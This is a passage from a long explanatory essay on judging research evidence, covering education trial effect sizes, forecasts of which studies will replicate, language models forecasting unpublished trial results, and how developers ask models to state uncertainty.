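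Vivalt found that programmes had smaller effects when governments ran them. A prediction interval doesn't account for this difference, because it is calculated on the assumption that the new site resembles the sites already studied. If researchers delivered a programme in every trial and an education ministry now plans to deliver it, the forecast should be lower as well as wider.

Large education trials usually find small effects, whatever the programme. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 trials commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation and a US government centre. The average effect was 0.06 SD, and the average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. An interval that wide means a standard error of about 0.08 SD, so a trial of a programme with a true effect of 0.06 SD would have about a 12% chance of finding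 a significant benefit.

Yeager and colleagues make a similar comparison with pre-registered trials of secondary school programmes in a US government scheme called i3. The median effect in those trials was 0.03 SD, and the two largest were 0.20 and 0.23 SD. The programmes typically cost several thousand dollars per pupil. By that standard, 0.11 SD from a lesson of under an hour is a good result, though far below the large gains some proponents once claimed.

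These averages are a better starting point for estimating a new education programme's effect than SCORE's 63% replication rate for education. Suppose a small trial reports that a reading programme raised scores by 0.40 SD, with a standard error of 0.20. If education programmes have an average effect of 0.06 SD and their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, the trial result gets 20% of the weight and the average gets 80%. The best estimate is then about 0.13 SD, a third of the reported effect.

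### When to believe that an effect differs between groups

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size of an effect. Peer norms may moderate the effect of the mindset lesson, just as officers' discretion may moderate the effect of body cameras. A school that knows about a real moderator can predict the lesson's effect on its own students better than it could from the average alone. But researchers can test many possible moderators, and these tests usually have low statistical power.

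A common mistake is to compare the significance of two effects instead of their sizes. Suppose a lesson raises girls' grades by 0.10 SD and boys' by 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.04. Only the girls' result is significant, so a paper might report that the lesson works only for girls. But the difference between the two effects is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.057, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.38).

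Properly testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes far more data than testing the overall effect. When a trial's pupils are split into two equal subgroups, the difference between the subgroups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect therefore takes 16 times as many pupils. So Macnamara and Burgoyne's failure to find any significant moderator among the 11 they tested is only weak evidence that none exists.

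The peer norms result avoids several of the usual faults. Yeager and colleagues predicted it, registered only two hypotheses about schools, randomised pupils within each school and tested the difference directly (p = 0.029). Statisticians who didn't know the hypotheses found a similar pattern with another method.

The result still comes from one set of 65 schools, and its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.21 grade points. The researchers also measured peer norms without changing them. Schools where pupils choose hard problems may have better maths teachers, who might be the reason the lesson works better there. If the idea that the lesson works better in such schools had a 40% chance of being right beforehand, and a result like this is four times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong, the probability rises to about 73%. The probability that a school could increase the lesson's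 effect by changing its peer norms should be lower, perhaps 50%, until an experiment tests this.

The focus on lower-achieving pupils deserves more confidence because earlier trials had suggested a benefit for the same group before the national experiment confirmed it. A US high school that uses the same online lesson has about an 80% chance of raising these pupils' grades, slightly below the model's 85% because only one national trial supports it. The chance of a gain of 0.20 SD or more is about 20%. For an English primary school considering the eight-week programme, the English trial should count for much more than the worldwide average. The chance of any gain in test scores there is about 50%.

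## Predicting which studies will replicate

Growth mindset lessons have had several large trials, but nobody repeats most published studies. Even SCORE could test only about 4% of its papers by repeating the research. Adam Russell, who came up with the programme at DARPA, hoped AI systems could learn to judge the rest. According to The New York Times (2026), he imagined something like a credit score for science. SCORE therefore had both people and machines predict its replication results.

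### Forecasts from groups and markets

Two teams collected human forecasts. One of them, repliCATS at the University of Melbourne, used a method called IDEA, short for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate" (*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*). Each member of a small group reads the claim and estimates the probability that it will replicate. The group then discusses its reasons, everyone makes a second estimate, and a formula combines the answers. Discussion lets one person point out a flaw that the others missed, and individual estimates make it harder for a confident speaker to decide the result.

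Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets. In a typical market of this kind, traders buy shares that pay $1 if a claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% will buy at 70 cents, which pushes the price up. The final price serves as the forecast.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked both teams' forecasts against 37 replications.

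| Measure | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, median | 73% | 68% |
| Accuracy, range | 68–76% | 59–78% |
| AUC, median | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AUC, range | 0.72–0.82 | 0.68–0.81 |

Accuracy is the share of claims for which a team correctly predicted whether they would replicate. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the team ranked the claims. It is the chance that the team gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

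The Center for Open Science summarised these results as success rates of 76% and 78%, the best figures each team achieved. Out of 37 claims, that is 28 and 29 correct answers, so the two methods differ by one claim. The 95% interval around 76% runs from about 60% to 87%.

A team's best score also tends to overstate how accurate its forecasts are. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset includes scores from 38 ways of combining the same people's estimates. If just ten methods each had a true accuracy of 68% and made independent errors, the best score on 37 claims would be about 80% by luck. The real methods share the same estimates, so luck raises the best score by less than that, but the median scores are still a better guide to how accurate the forecasts would be on new claims.

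Neither accuracy nor AUC shows whether the probabilities were right. A forecaster who gives 51% to every claim that replicates and 49% to every claim that fails has perfect accuracy and a perfect AUC, but a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%. Neither measure detects overconfidence either. A forecaster who is right 76% of the time and always claims to be 76% sure has a Brier score of 0.18. Claiming to be 99% sure with the same accuracy worsens the score to 0.24.

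Earlier forecasts did better on this measure than always saying 50% would. Gordon (2019) pooled 103 replications from four projects and found that markets classified 73% correctly, with a Brier score of 0.192. The average survey answer was right 66% of the time and scored 0.205. Participants whose answers varied more from study to study tended to be more accurate, and averaging only the answers of the quarter who varied most improved the survey forecast. Those who stayed close to one number seem to have had less information.

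Forecasting may be harder for new and unusual research. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), experienced participants using a structured group method had an average accuracy of 0.57 on 29 replications.

### Machines that learned from human judgements

Before SCORE, machine forecasts had looked promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained a model on earlier replications, and it correctly predicted the outcomes of about 71% of new ones. SCORE funded three systems that were more ambitious. Synthetic Markets used trading bots, while MACROSCORE and A+ drew on methods such as networks of linked facts and analysis of a paper's arguments. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the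 systems' scores matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

The developers had designed the systems to predict what experts would say, because SCORE had thousands of expert assessments and few replication results. That choice could explain much of the failure. When half of claims replicate, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between forecasts and outcomes. If a machine's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' scores and add no information about the outcomes beyond them, their correlation with the outcomes will be about 0.40 × 0.45, or 0.18, an AUC of about 0.60. Researchers would need replication results for around 240 claims to detect a correlation that weak with 80% power.

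A machine trained on experts' judgements could do even worse if it copies the wrong part of them. Experts might trust a famous journal or distrust a surprising title, and a machine can learn those habits more easily than it can learn to notice a badly chosen control group. But the machine can also become better than a typical expert if experts' errors are random, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of examples, though errors that most experts share won't.

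Human judgements are probably not the whole explanation, because a related system trained on real outcomes had the same problem. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) built a market of simple software agents using the results of 402 replications. The system reduced each paper to 41 features, such as its statistics, authors' records and journal. Each agent represented one past study and bought shares when a new paper resembled that study.

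The agents traded on 30 SCORE claims, of which 17 replicated. Their final prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that every claim would replicate. The average price was 0.67 for claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that failed. These prices give a Brier score of 0.249. When human researchers traded alongside the agents, the prices varied more, but the score was still 0.246. Chakravorti and colleagues report that the mixed markets did as well as or better than the agents alone in four of six fields, but each field had only five claims.

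The SCORE systems also predate the wide availability of large language models, as Brian Nosek, the Center for Open Science's director, said in an interview with Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*. The Center ran a public competition to test newer methods.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

Competitors received the text of each claim, details of the paper, and the effect size and p-value where available, and estimated the probability that the claim would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that in the first round, all ten teams did better than random numbers, but none did better than answering 50% every time.

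The organisers then released the outcomes of those claims for teams to train on, and the Center for Open Science found a large improvement in the next round. But it reports that only about half of the teams beat the 50% forecast in the third round. The table uses each team's best model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with results | 132 | 130 | 41 |
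| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of all claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Share of top-rated and bottom-rated fifths that replicated | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

Judging by the best model is generous, because a team could submit several sets of forecasts and one could score well by luck. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The typical entry therefore still did worse than the human forecasters in SCORE, although the top models matched or beat earlier efforts on some sets of claims. The gains probably came partly from the new training data, but seven of the 15 teams were also new and language models had improved, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

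The parts of the Brier score explain why such a clear improvement in sorting had a modest effect. In round 2, the top-rated fifth of claims replicated 78% of the time, 23 points above the average, and the bottom fifth 33% of the time, 22 points below it. If the middle claims replicated at about the average rate, the resolution was:

$$0.2 \times 0.23^2 + 0.2 \times 0.22^2 \approx 0.020$$

The uncertainty term was 0.247, so a perfectly calibrated model with that resolution would have scored about 0.227. The Center wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a practical way to evaluate research. To reach that threshold, a model would have to do roughly as well as one that splits claims into two equal groups, with about 72% replicating in one group and 28% in the other.

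The round 3 gap, between 61% and 29%, was nearly as wide, but resolution depends on squared distances from the average, so it fell by half, to about 0.010. A lower base rate then offset most of that 0.010. Teams had trained on claims that replicated 52 to 55% of the time, and only 46% of the new ones did. A model whose forecasts average 55% when the true rate is 46% has a calibration error of at least 0.09², or 0.008. Its Brier score would be about 0.248 − 0.010 + 0.008 = 0.246, just under the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% for every claim, and a little overconfidence would raise it above 0.25. Many models were overconfident, since the claims with the highest scores replicated far less often than the scores implied.

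The new claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, while the earlier ones came from SCORE. Chance could also explain the lower replication rate, because the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. With 41 claims, each model's top-rated fifth contained only about eight. The Center promised a more thorough analysis for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December.

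When a user asks about a field with few replications, an AI system may rank papers sensibly by how likely they are to replicate and still give probabilities that are all ten percentage points too high. In criminology, for example, nobody knows the overall replication rate well enough to rule that out.

### What the p-value already shows

The original p-value contains much of the information forecasters use. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without psychology doctorates predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from a description of the study alone, and 67% when they also knew how strong the original evidence was.

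Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, built a forecast from p-values alone. They first estimated how true effects are distributed in a field, correcting for publication bias. Let *z* be a study's true effect divided by its standard error, and π(*z*) the distribution of *z* across studies, made symmetrical around zero. Let *c* be the test statistic that matches the published p-value, such as 1.96 for p = 0.05. The chance that a new study of the same size will be significant in the same direction is then:

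$$r(p) = \frac{\int [1-\Phi(1.96-z)]\,\varphi(c-z)\,\pi(z)\,dz}{\int \varphi(c-z)\,\pi(z)\,dz}$$

The formula averages the power of a new study over every possible true effect, weighting each effect by how well it fits the published result and how common it is in the field.

| Literature | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p-value needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics experiments | 25% | 40% | 46% | 0.00006 |
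| Psychology | 22% | 37% | 44% | 0.00005 |
| Social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science* | 10% | 23% | 33% | 0.0001 |

These chances are low mainly because the original studies were small. The chances apply to a replication with the same sample size, but replication projects usually recruit more people. Vu and Faridani estimate that the larger samples in three such projects raised replication rates by about a third.

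After adjustment for those larger samples, the p-value forecast had a Brier score of 0.216 on 70 replications, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets. The difference is tiny. The forecast did better in economics, the markets did better on the *Nature* and *Science* studies, and the two tied in psychology. Still, it is impressive that a forecast using one number from each paper matched markets of experts who could read the papers.

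If journals select papers only on their p-values, publication bias doesn't change the replication forecast for a given p-value, because every paper with p = 0.04 had the same chance of being published. It changes how many such papers a reader sees. *P*-hacking, however, can change the forecast. Vu and Faridani point out that nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 hardly matters, since results with those p-values have almost the same chance of replicating. Turning 0.30 into 0.04 would matter a great deal, and a reader couldn't detect it from the abstract.

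A low chance of replicating also doesn't mean a claim is false. Among economics experiments with p = 0.05, the model implies that about 16% have a true effect close to zero. A successful replication of the same size would lower that to 2%, while a failed one would raise it only to 21%. For the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the figure before any replication is 76%, though that estimate is based on only 21 studies.

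The method's good results come from laboratory and online experiments, and it may do less well elsewhere. The claims in the first round of the Challenge covered a wider range of social science, and teams couldn't beat 50% even though they had p-values for many of them. Vu and Faridani's estimates are more relevant to policy questions because they come from economics journals. At p = 0.05, the estimated chance of replicating is 34% for randomised trials and between 43% and 50% for methods that use observational data. Observational studies do better because their samples are larger. But a pattern that replicates may still have a different cause from the one proposed, as with the survey of mentored teenagers.

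### Whether other checks help

If no one has tried to replicate a paper, an AI system might look for other signs of quality, such as whether its results reproduce. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared these signs across SCORE. The pairwise correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is unreliable because the researchers mostly tested robustness on papers that had already reproduced.

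Even a correlation of 0.30 is only modestly useful. If half of all papers pass each of two checks, passing one raises the chance of passing the other from 50% to 65%. A field can also do well on one check and poorly on the other. Education had the highest replication rate but the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate but one of the highest reproduction rates (70%).

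Human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication results, ranging from −0.10 to 0.47. Other possible indicators of credibility were weaker, with a median absolute correlation of 0.08 with the three checks. A long list of reassuring features could therefore make an AI system more confident without improving its forecast much, especially if the features overlap.

### How far from 50% to go

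The correlation between forecasts and outcomes limits how far a calibrated forecaster should usually move from the base rate. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts. If half of claims replicate, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so:

$$\text{SD of forecasts} = 0.5 \times r, \qquad \text{Brier score} = 0.25\,(1-r^2)$$

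Here *r* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

| Correlation with outcomes | Typical distance from 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 points | 0.248 |
| 0.23, the median in SCORE | 12 points | 0.237 |
| 0.45, similar to the human forecasters | 23 points | 0.199 |
| 0.60 | 30 points | 0.160 |

A model that forecasts as well as SCORE's human groups should therefore give most single, unreplicated papers a chance of replicating between about 30% and 70%. If its record is closer to the median in SCORE, most of its forecasts should be between 40% and 60%. Frequent forecasts of 90% would require an ability to tell good papers from bad ones that neither people nor machines have shown in these tests. Moving every forecast 20 points too far would cancel about four-fifths of what the human forecasters gained from sorting the claims.

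Some papers justify a more extreme estimate. A model could reasonably give a large, pre-registered experiment with a p-value below 0.0001 an 80 to 85% chance of replicating. It might give 20 to 25% to a small laboratory study with a surprising result and a p-value just under 0.05, even if the replication will be larger. A model should have evidence from outside the paper, such as other trials of the same idea or proof that the data are wrong, before it goes below 10% or above 90%.

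The invented mentoring trial had 400 teenagers and a p-value of 0.046. Vu and Faridani's figure for randomised trials in economics suggests a second trial of the same size would have about a 35% chance of finding a significant reduction in arrests. That is lower than the 52% from the earlier power calculation, which assumed the true effect was as large as the published one. A much larger trial might have a 45% chance. An AI system could give that 45% estimate and still say there is a 75% chance that mentoring lowered arrests in the original city, because the true effect may be too small for even the larger trial to detect reliably.

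## Forecasting the results of trials not yet published

In the Predicting Replicability Challenge, models judged claims that journals had already published, but policymakers often need a forecast before any result exists. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked language models to predict the size of each effect from researchers' plans for trials. The models' forecasts were clearly more accurate than simple benchmarks, and most of the models were about as uncertain as they should have been.

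### From a registered plan to a forecast

Economists often register a trial by filing a dated public description of it, and some add a detailed plan for the analysis. Vivalt searched two public registries for studies whose results first became public in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 papers had suitable dates and enough detail. They covered interventions such as AI tutoring in schools, online buddies for job seekers, and training to help restaurants in Peru waste less food.

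Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model received the finished papers. Each question specified an intervention, a group of people, an outcome and a unit. One question was how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would add to the probability that a shop visitor bought something.

A separate step extracted results from the papers and paired each question with at most one of them. This pairing is difficult because researchers often report a different time period or subgroup from the one they planned. Vivalt's procedure scored each pair from 0 to 100 for how well the question and result matched, and included two further checks for substantive mismatches. None of these checks had access to the forecasts, so a question couldn't be discarded because its forecast was bad. The plans yielded 14,103 questions. Of these,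 5,307 had a matching result, which Vivalt could convert to SD units for 3,171 questions. After the remaining checks, the main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

The forecasting models received the plan and the question and had no internet access. They gave an average forecast and several quantiles. The 10th percentile is the value that the result has a 10% chance of falling below, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval. Because the models were predicting the estimate the paper would report, their intervals had to allow for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the true effect.

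### Checks for leaked results

If a trial's results were in a model's training data, the model would be recalling them rather than forecasting them. Vivalt therefore tested each model on papers released after its developer's stated cutoff date. Three models could be tested on papers from January 2026 onwards and two on papers from February onwards. Astra, the newest, could be tested only on papers from May onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers.

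Results can become public before the paper does, through seminar abstracts, slides or interviews. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded any paper with even one result that had appeared early. The models also had to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the 39 papers but did flag some in papers that Vivalt had already excluded, so this check could catch at least some leaks. Finally, Vivalt removed up to about half of the 39 papers, starting with those each model had forecast best. The models still did better than the benchmark on the rest, which would be unlikely if a few leaked papers had produced their advantage.

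The plans could also have leaked results, because some described pilot studies. A plan for a trial on nursing home admissions reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in the pilot. That trial and a Brazilian one on news subscriptions, which also had pilot results, supplied 594 of Astra's 862 questions. Vivalt gave every paper equal weight when averaging squared errors, which limits the influence of these two trials. Excluding all papers with pilot findings raises Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.023, still well below the benchmark's 0.038 on the same papers.

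### How large the errors were

The main benchmark, the leave-one-paper-out mean, predicts the effects in each paper by averaging the effects in all the other papers. Its median error on the May sample was 0.082 SD, and Astra's was 0.053. In the invented mentoring trial, an error of 0.053 SD would be about 0.06 arrests per teenager per year. Astra's average error was 0.098 SD, almost twice its median, because a few of its forecasts were far off.

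The table shows mean squared errors for papers released from May onwards. The last column covers the 19 papers with known standard errors and excludes the part of the error due to sampling.

| Forecast | All 21 papers | Sampling error removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
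| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The adjustment uses the fact that a reported estimate differs from the true effect by chance. If *f* is the forecast, τ the true effect and τ̂ the reported one, with standard error SE, then on average:

$$E[(f-\hat{\tau})^2] = E[(f-\tau)^2] + \text{SE}^2$$

Subtracting the squared standard error from the squared forecast error leaves the part due to the forecaster. For Astra, sampling error made up almost 40% of the total on the papers where Vivalt could measure it. The remaining 0.0145 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.12 SD around the true effect. That is still large compared with the effects of most policies, so there is a real chance that a programme with a forecast effect of 0.10 SD does nothing.

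The forecasts were also slightly too extreme. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the reported effect was about 0.086 SD higher on average. Running Astra again on the same questions changed its forecasts by 0.011 SD on average, far less than its average error. Agreement between runs therefore shows little about accuracy, as with repeated AI analyses of one dataset.

A user who already has a good meta-analysis may gain less from such a forecast. In Vivalt's 2020 collection of development studies, averaging earlier studies of the same intervention predicted the next study's result with a median error of 0.093 SD. But effects in that collection were larger than in the May sample, and after Vivalt rescaled them to match, Astra's lower squared error could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

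### Testing the intervals

For intervals, the test of calibration is coverage, the share of results that fall inside them. With *N* questions, results *y* and forecast percentiles *q*₁₀ and *q*₉₀, it is:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[q_{10,n} \le y_n \le q_{90,n}\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the result falls inside the interval and 0 when it doesn't. For an 80% interval, coverage should be close to 80%. Five of the models had coverage between 74.7% and 82.9%, and their gaps from 80% could be due to chance. But GPT-5.1 had coverage of 65.3%, so it was overconfident.

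The test isn't very precise, because questions from one paper tend to succeed or fail together. The margin of error around 80% would be under three percentage points if Astra's 862 questions were all independent, and about 17 points if the questions from each paper always succeeded or failed together. The true margin is somewhere in between.

A forecaster's 80% intervals can also contain exactly 80% of the results even if the forecaster doesn't know which questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, with forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 0.20 SD. One forecaster uses narrow intervals for the easy questions and wide ones for the hard ones, so that each kind has 80% coverage. Another uses ±0.17 SD for every forecast. This also gives 80% coverage overall, but the intervals contain nearly all the easy results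 and only about 60% of the hard ones.

The interval score, a proper scoring rule for intervals, can tell the two apart. For an 80% interval from *l* to *u*, it adds the width to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside:

$$S = (u-l) + 10\max(l-y,\,0) + 10\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower is better. The forecaster who adjusts the width averages about 0.44, and the one who doesn't averages 0.56.

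Vivalt tested for this kind of skill by sorting questions into five groups according to the width of the model's interval. Wider intervals generally went with larger errors, so the models had some ability to recognise hard questions. Part of this ability could come from simple arithmetic on sample size. If a plan describes a subgroup of 100 people, a model can infer that the estimate will be noisy without any information about the intervention.

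### Simulating people who answer surveys

The economist Steve Bickley describes a related study, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in *Nature* in 2026, that used a less direct method. The researchers collected 70 pre-registered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4, a much older model than those in Vivalt's study, descriptions of imaginary Americans and asked how each would respond to the experimental messages. They used the difference between the simulated answers in two groups as the predicted effect.

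The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain the result. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

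The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. According to Bickley, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation doesn't detect this error, because it stays the same when every prediction doubles. Yet a forecast of exactly twice the true effect is no closer than a forecast of zero. Such a model could help a health department choose between two vaccination messages but would badly overestimate how many more people would get vaccinated.

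Researchers can correct a constant exaggeration by halving the forecasts, but they need results from similar experiments to estimate the correction. The forecasts in Vivalt's study needed much less correction. The two studies used different models, methods and kinds of experiment, so comparing them can't show whether asking a model for the effect directly works better than having it simulate people.

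Other evidence suggests that simulations can be convincing and still wrong about effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports only a weak correlation between how closely simulated answers resembled real ones and how accurately they predicted an intervention's effect. Choosing the most realistic model or prompt sometimes made the predicted effects worse. The pattern also appeared in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

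The gap was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, and the models seemed to predict changes in behaviour from changes in opinion. The English growth mindset trial shows why that is risky, because its lessons changed pupils' beliefs without raising their test scores.

### How well people forecast trials

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers post questions about their studies' results before those results are public. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the platform, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. The average forecast was a useful guide to the actual effect, but forecasters tended to overestimate effects. The academics who predicted the effects of government nudges also overestimated them.

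Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. In a post about the paper, Vivalt (2025) attributed this to overconfident individuals, whom the platform could follow across studies. So a policymaker who picks the most confident-sounding adviser may do worse than one who picks at random.

The models' errors, by contrast, were smaller when their intervals were narrower. This doesn't prove that models' confidence is a better guide to accuracy than people's, because the two studies measured confidence differently. Vivalt's 2026 study also included no human forecasts of the same questions, so it doesn't show that Astra would be more accurate than a group of economists.

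DellaVigna and Vivalt found a group of people who were consistently accurate across studies, and they recommend giving such people's forecasts more weight and shrinking the combined forecast to allow for optimism. An AI's forecast could be included in the combined forecast too. Bickley reports that in the survey experiments, combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

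### Why trials were easier than replications

A forecaster who sorted claims as well as the typical team in the second round of the replication challenge would have had about 8% less squared error than one who always stated the base rate. Astra's squared error was 39% lower than that of a forecast using the average of other papers. The two percentages come from different tasks, and the best models in 2026 were stronger than many of those in the challenge. Three features of the tasks probably explain much of the rest of the gap.

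Most of the effects were small, so forecasts near zero were rarely far off, which makes a median error of 0.053 SD less impressive than it sounds. The small effects can't explain why Astra did better than the benchmarks, though, since the benchmarks had the same advantage.

A forecast of an effect's size can be scored by how close it is to the trial's estimate, whereas a forecast of whether a replication will succeed is scored only against a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a forecaster knows that a programme's true effect is exactly 0.10 SD, and a new trial has a standard error of 0.05 SD. The trial has about a 52% chance of finding a significant benefit, so even this forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as for always saying 50%. But a forecast of 0.10 SD would miss the trial's estimate by a median of only 0.034 SD. Many replications have close to even odds of success, and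 skill can't make their outcomes predictable.

How findings were selected also affects how hard they are to forecast. SCORE tested only claims with positive results, so every original study seemed to have found something, and forecasters had to guess which findings luck or *p*-hacking had exaggerated. Vivalt's trials had plans that specified many of the outcomes in advance, and 37 of the 39 papers used random assignment. The questions also covered a wide range of main effects, subgroups and follow-up periods, and many of the effects were small or zero. It's easier to rank a tutoring programme above a single email than to rank two surprising findings that both reached significance.

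Registration doesn't remove selection completely. Researchers may never write up a disappointing trial, and about 62% of the questions drawn from the plans had no matching result. Many of those questions were about variations that no paper would normally report, but some may have been about outcomes the researchers chose to leave out. A model could therefore predict published results well and still be too optimistic about trials in general.

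### Questions outside the test

The models predicted the estimate a research team would report, which can differ from the policy's actual effect. For minimum wages, the difference is large. A model might accurately predict a new paper's result based on whether the paper uses Neumark's methods or Dube's, without any information about whether jobs disappeared. Nobody could score its forecast of the true effect, because economists don't agree on what that effect is.

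Only two papers in Vivalt's sample reported non-randomised studies. They examined school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with US food assistance, both by comparing changes over time between places or groups. Two papers are too few to show how well models forecast observational research. Vivalt also did not separately test whether models can predict effects ten years later, or what happens when a government expands a small programme to a whole country. A national programme may have to hire less experienced staff, and it can change wages or prices that a small trial does not affect.

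The models also had far more information than a typical user supplies. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, although the pattern varied and the studies with longer plans may have been easier to predict for other reasons. Someone who asks "would mentoring cut crime here?" gives no sample size, description of the mentors or follow-up period. A system should ask for those details or widen its interval.

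### From quantiles to the chance of a worthwhile effect

Suppose a city plans a mentoring trial with 2,000 teenagers and asks a model what to expect. Mentoring costs $1,200 per teenager, and the city values each arrest avoided at $10,000. The programme breaks even if it prevents 0.12 arrests per teenager per year, which is 0.10 SD. The model forecasts the reduction the trial will report, giving a 10th percentile of −0.03 SD, a median of 0.06 and a 90th percentile of 0.15.

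If the forecast follows a normal curve, the distance between the two outer percentiles is 2.56 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the reported effect is therefore 0.18 / 2.56, or 0.070. This includes sampling error, which is about 0.045 SD in a trial of this size. The city cares about the true effect, so the next step is to remove that error:

$$s_{\text{true}} = \sqrt{0.070^2 - 0.045^2} \approx 0.054$$

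$$P(\text{true effect} \ge 0.10) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.10-0.06}{0.054}\right) \approx 23\%$$

The table compares this answer with three others that the city could get from the same forecast.

| Quantity | Chance of any reduction | Chance of at least 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Effect that the trial reports | 80% | 28% |
| True effect in the trial | 87% | 23% |
| True effect in the trial, if the model is as overconfident as GPT-5.1 | 76% | 32% |
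| True effect in a different city | 70% | 36% |

The third row widens the forecast because GPT-5.1's 80% intervals contained only about 65% of results. Correcting for this overconfidence lowers the probability of any benefit at all but raises the probability of a worthwhile one, because the break-even point is above the median forecast. The last row starts from the second row and assumes that true effects vary between cities with a standard deviation of 0.10, as they seemed to between schools in the growth mindset research. A normal curve may also understate the chance of a very large effect, because the results in Vivalt's sample had a long tail of unusually successful interventions. A system could partly correct for this by asking the model for more quantiles.

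On these numbers, the city shouldn't adopt mentoring permanently, because the expected benefit of 0.06 SD is worth about $720 per teenager and the programme costs $1,200. A trial might still be worth running, since mentoring has roughly a one in four chance of paying for itself.

A foundation that can test many programmes and expand only the best should give more weight to the upper end of each forecast. In Vivalt's data, ranking questions by the 90th percentile of their forecasts instead of the average would change between 21% and 40% of the top tenth. Some questions would rise only because their trials were small and their estimates noisy, so the foundation should remove the sampling error before ranking.

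## How language models state contested findings today

The models in Vivalt's study gave medians and percentiles because the experiment required them. Someone who asks an AI system whether body cameras work usually gets a few paragraphs that convey confidence through phrases such as "studies show" or "the evidence is mixed". Developers and the US government have published rules for such answers, and researchers have started to measure how models behave.

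### The rules on uncertainty

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to match the evidence, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, and wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It considers deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, a form of dishonesty and calls them "epistemic cowardice". On political and social topics, it wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

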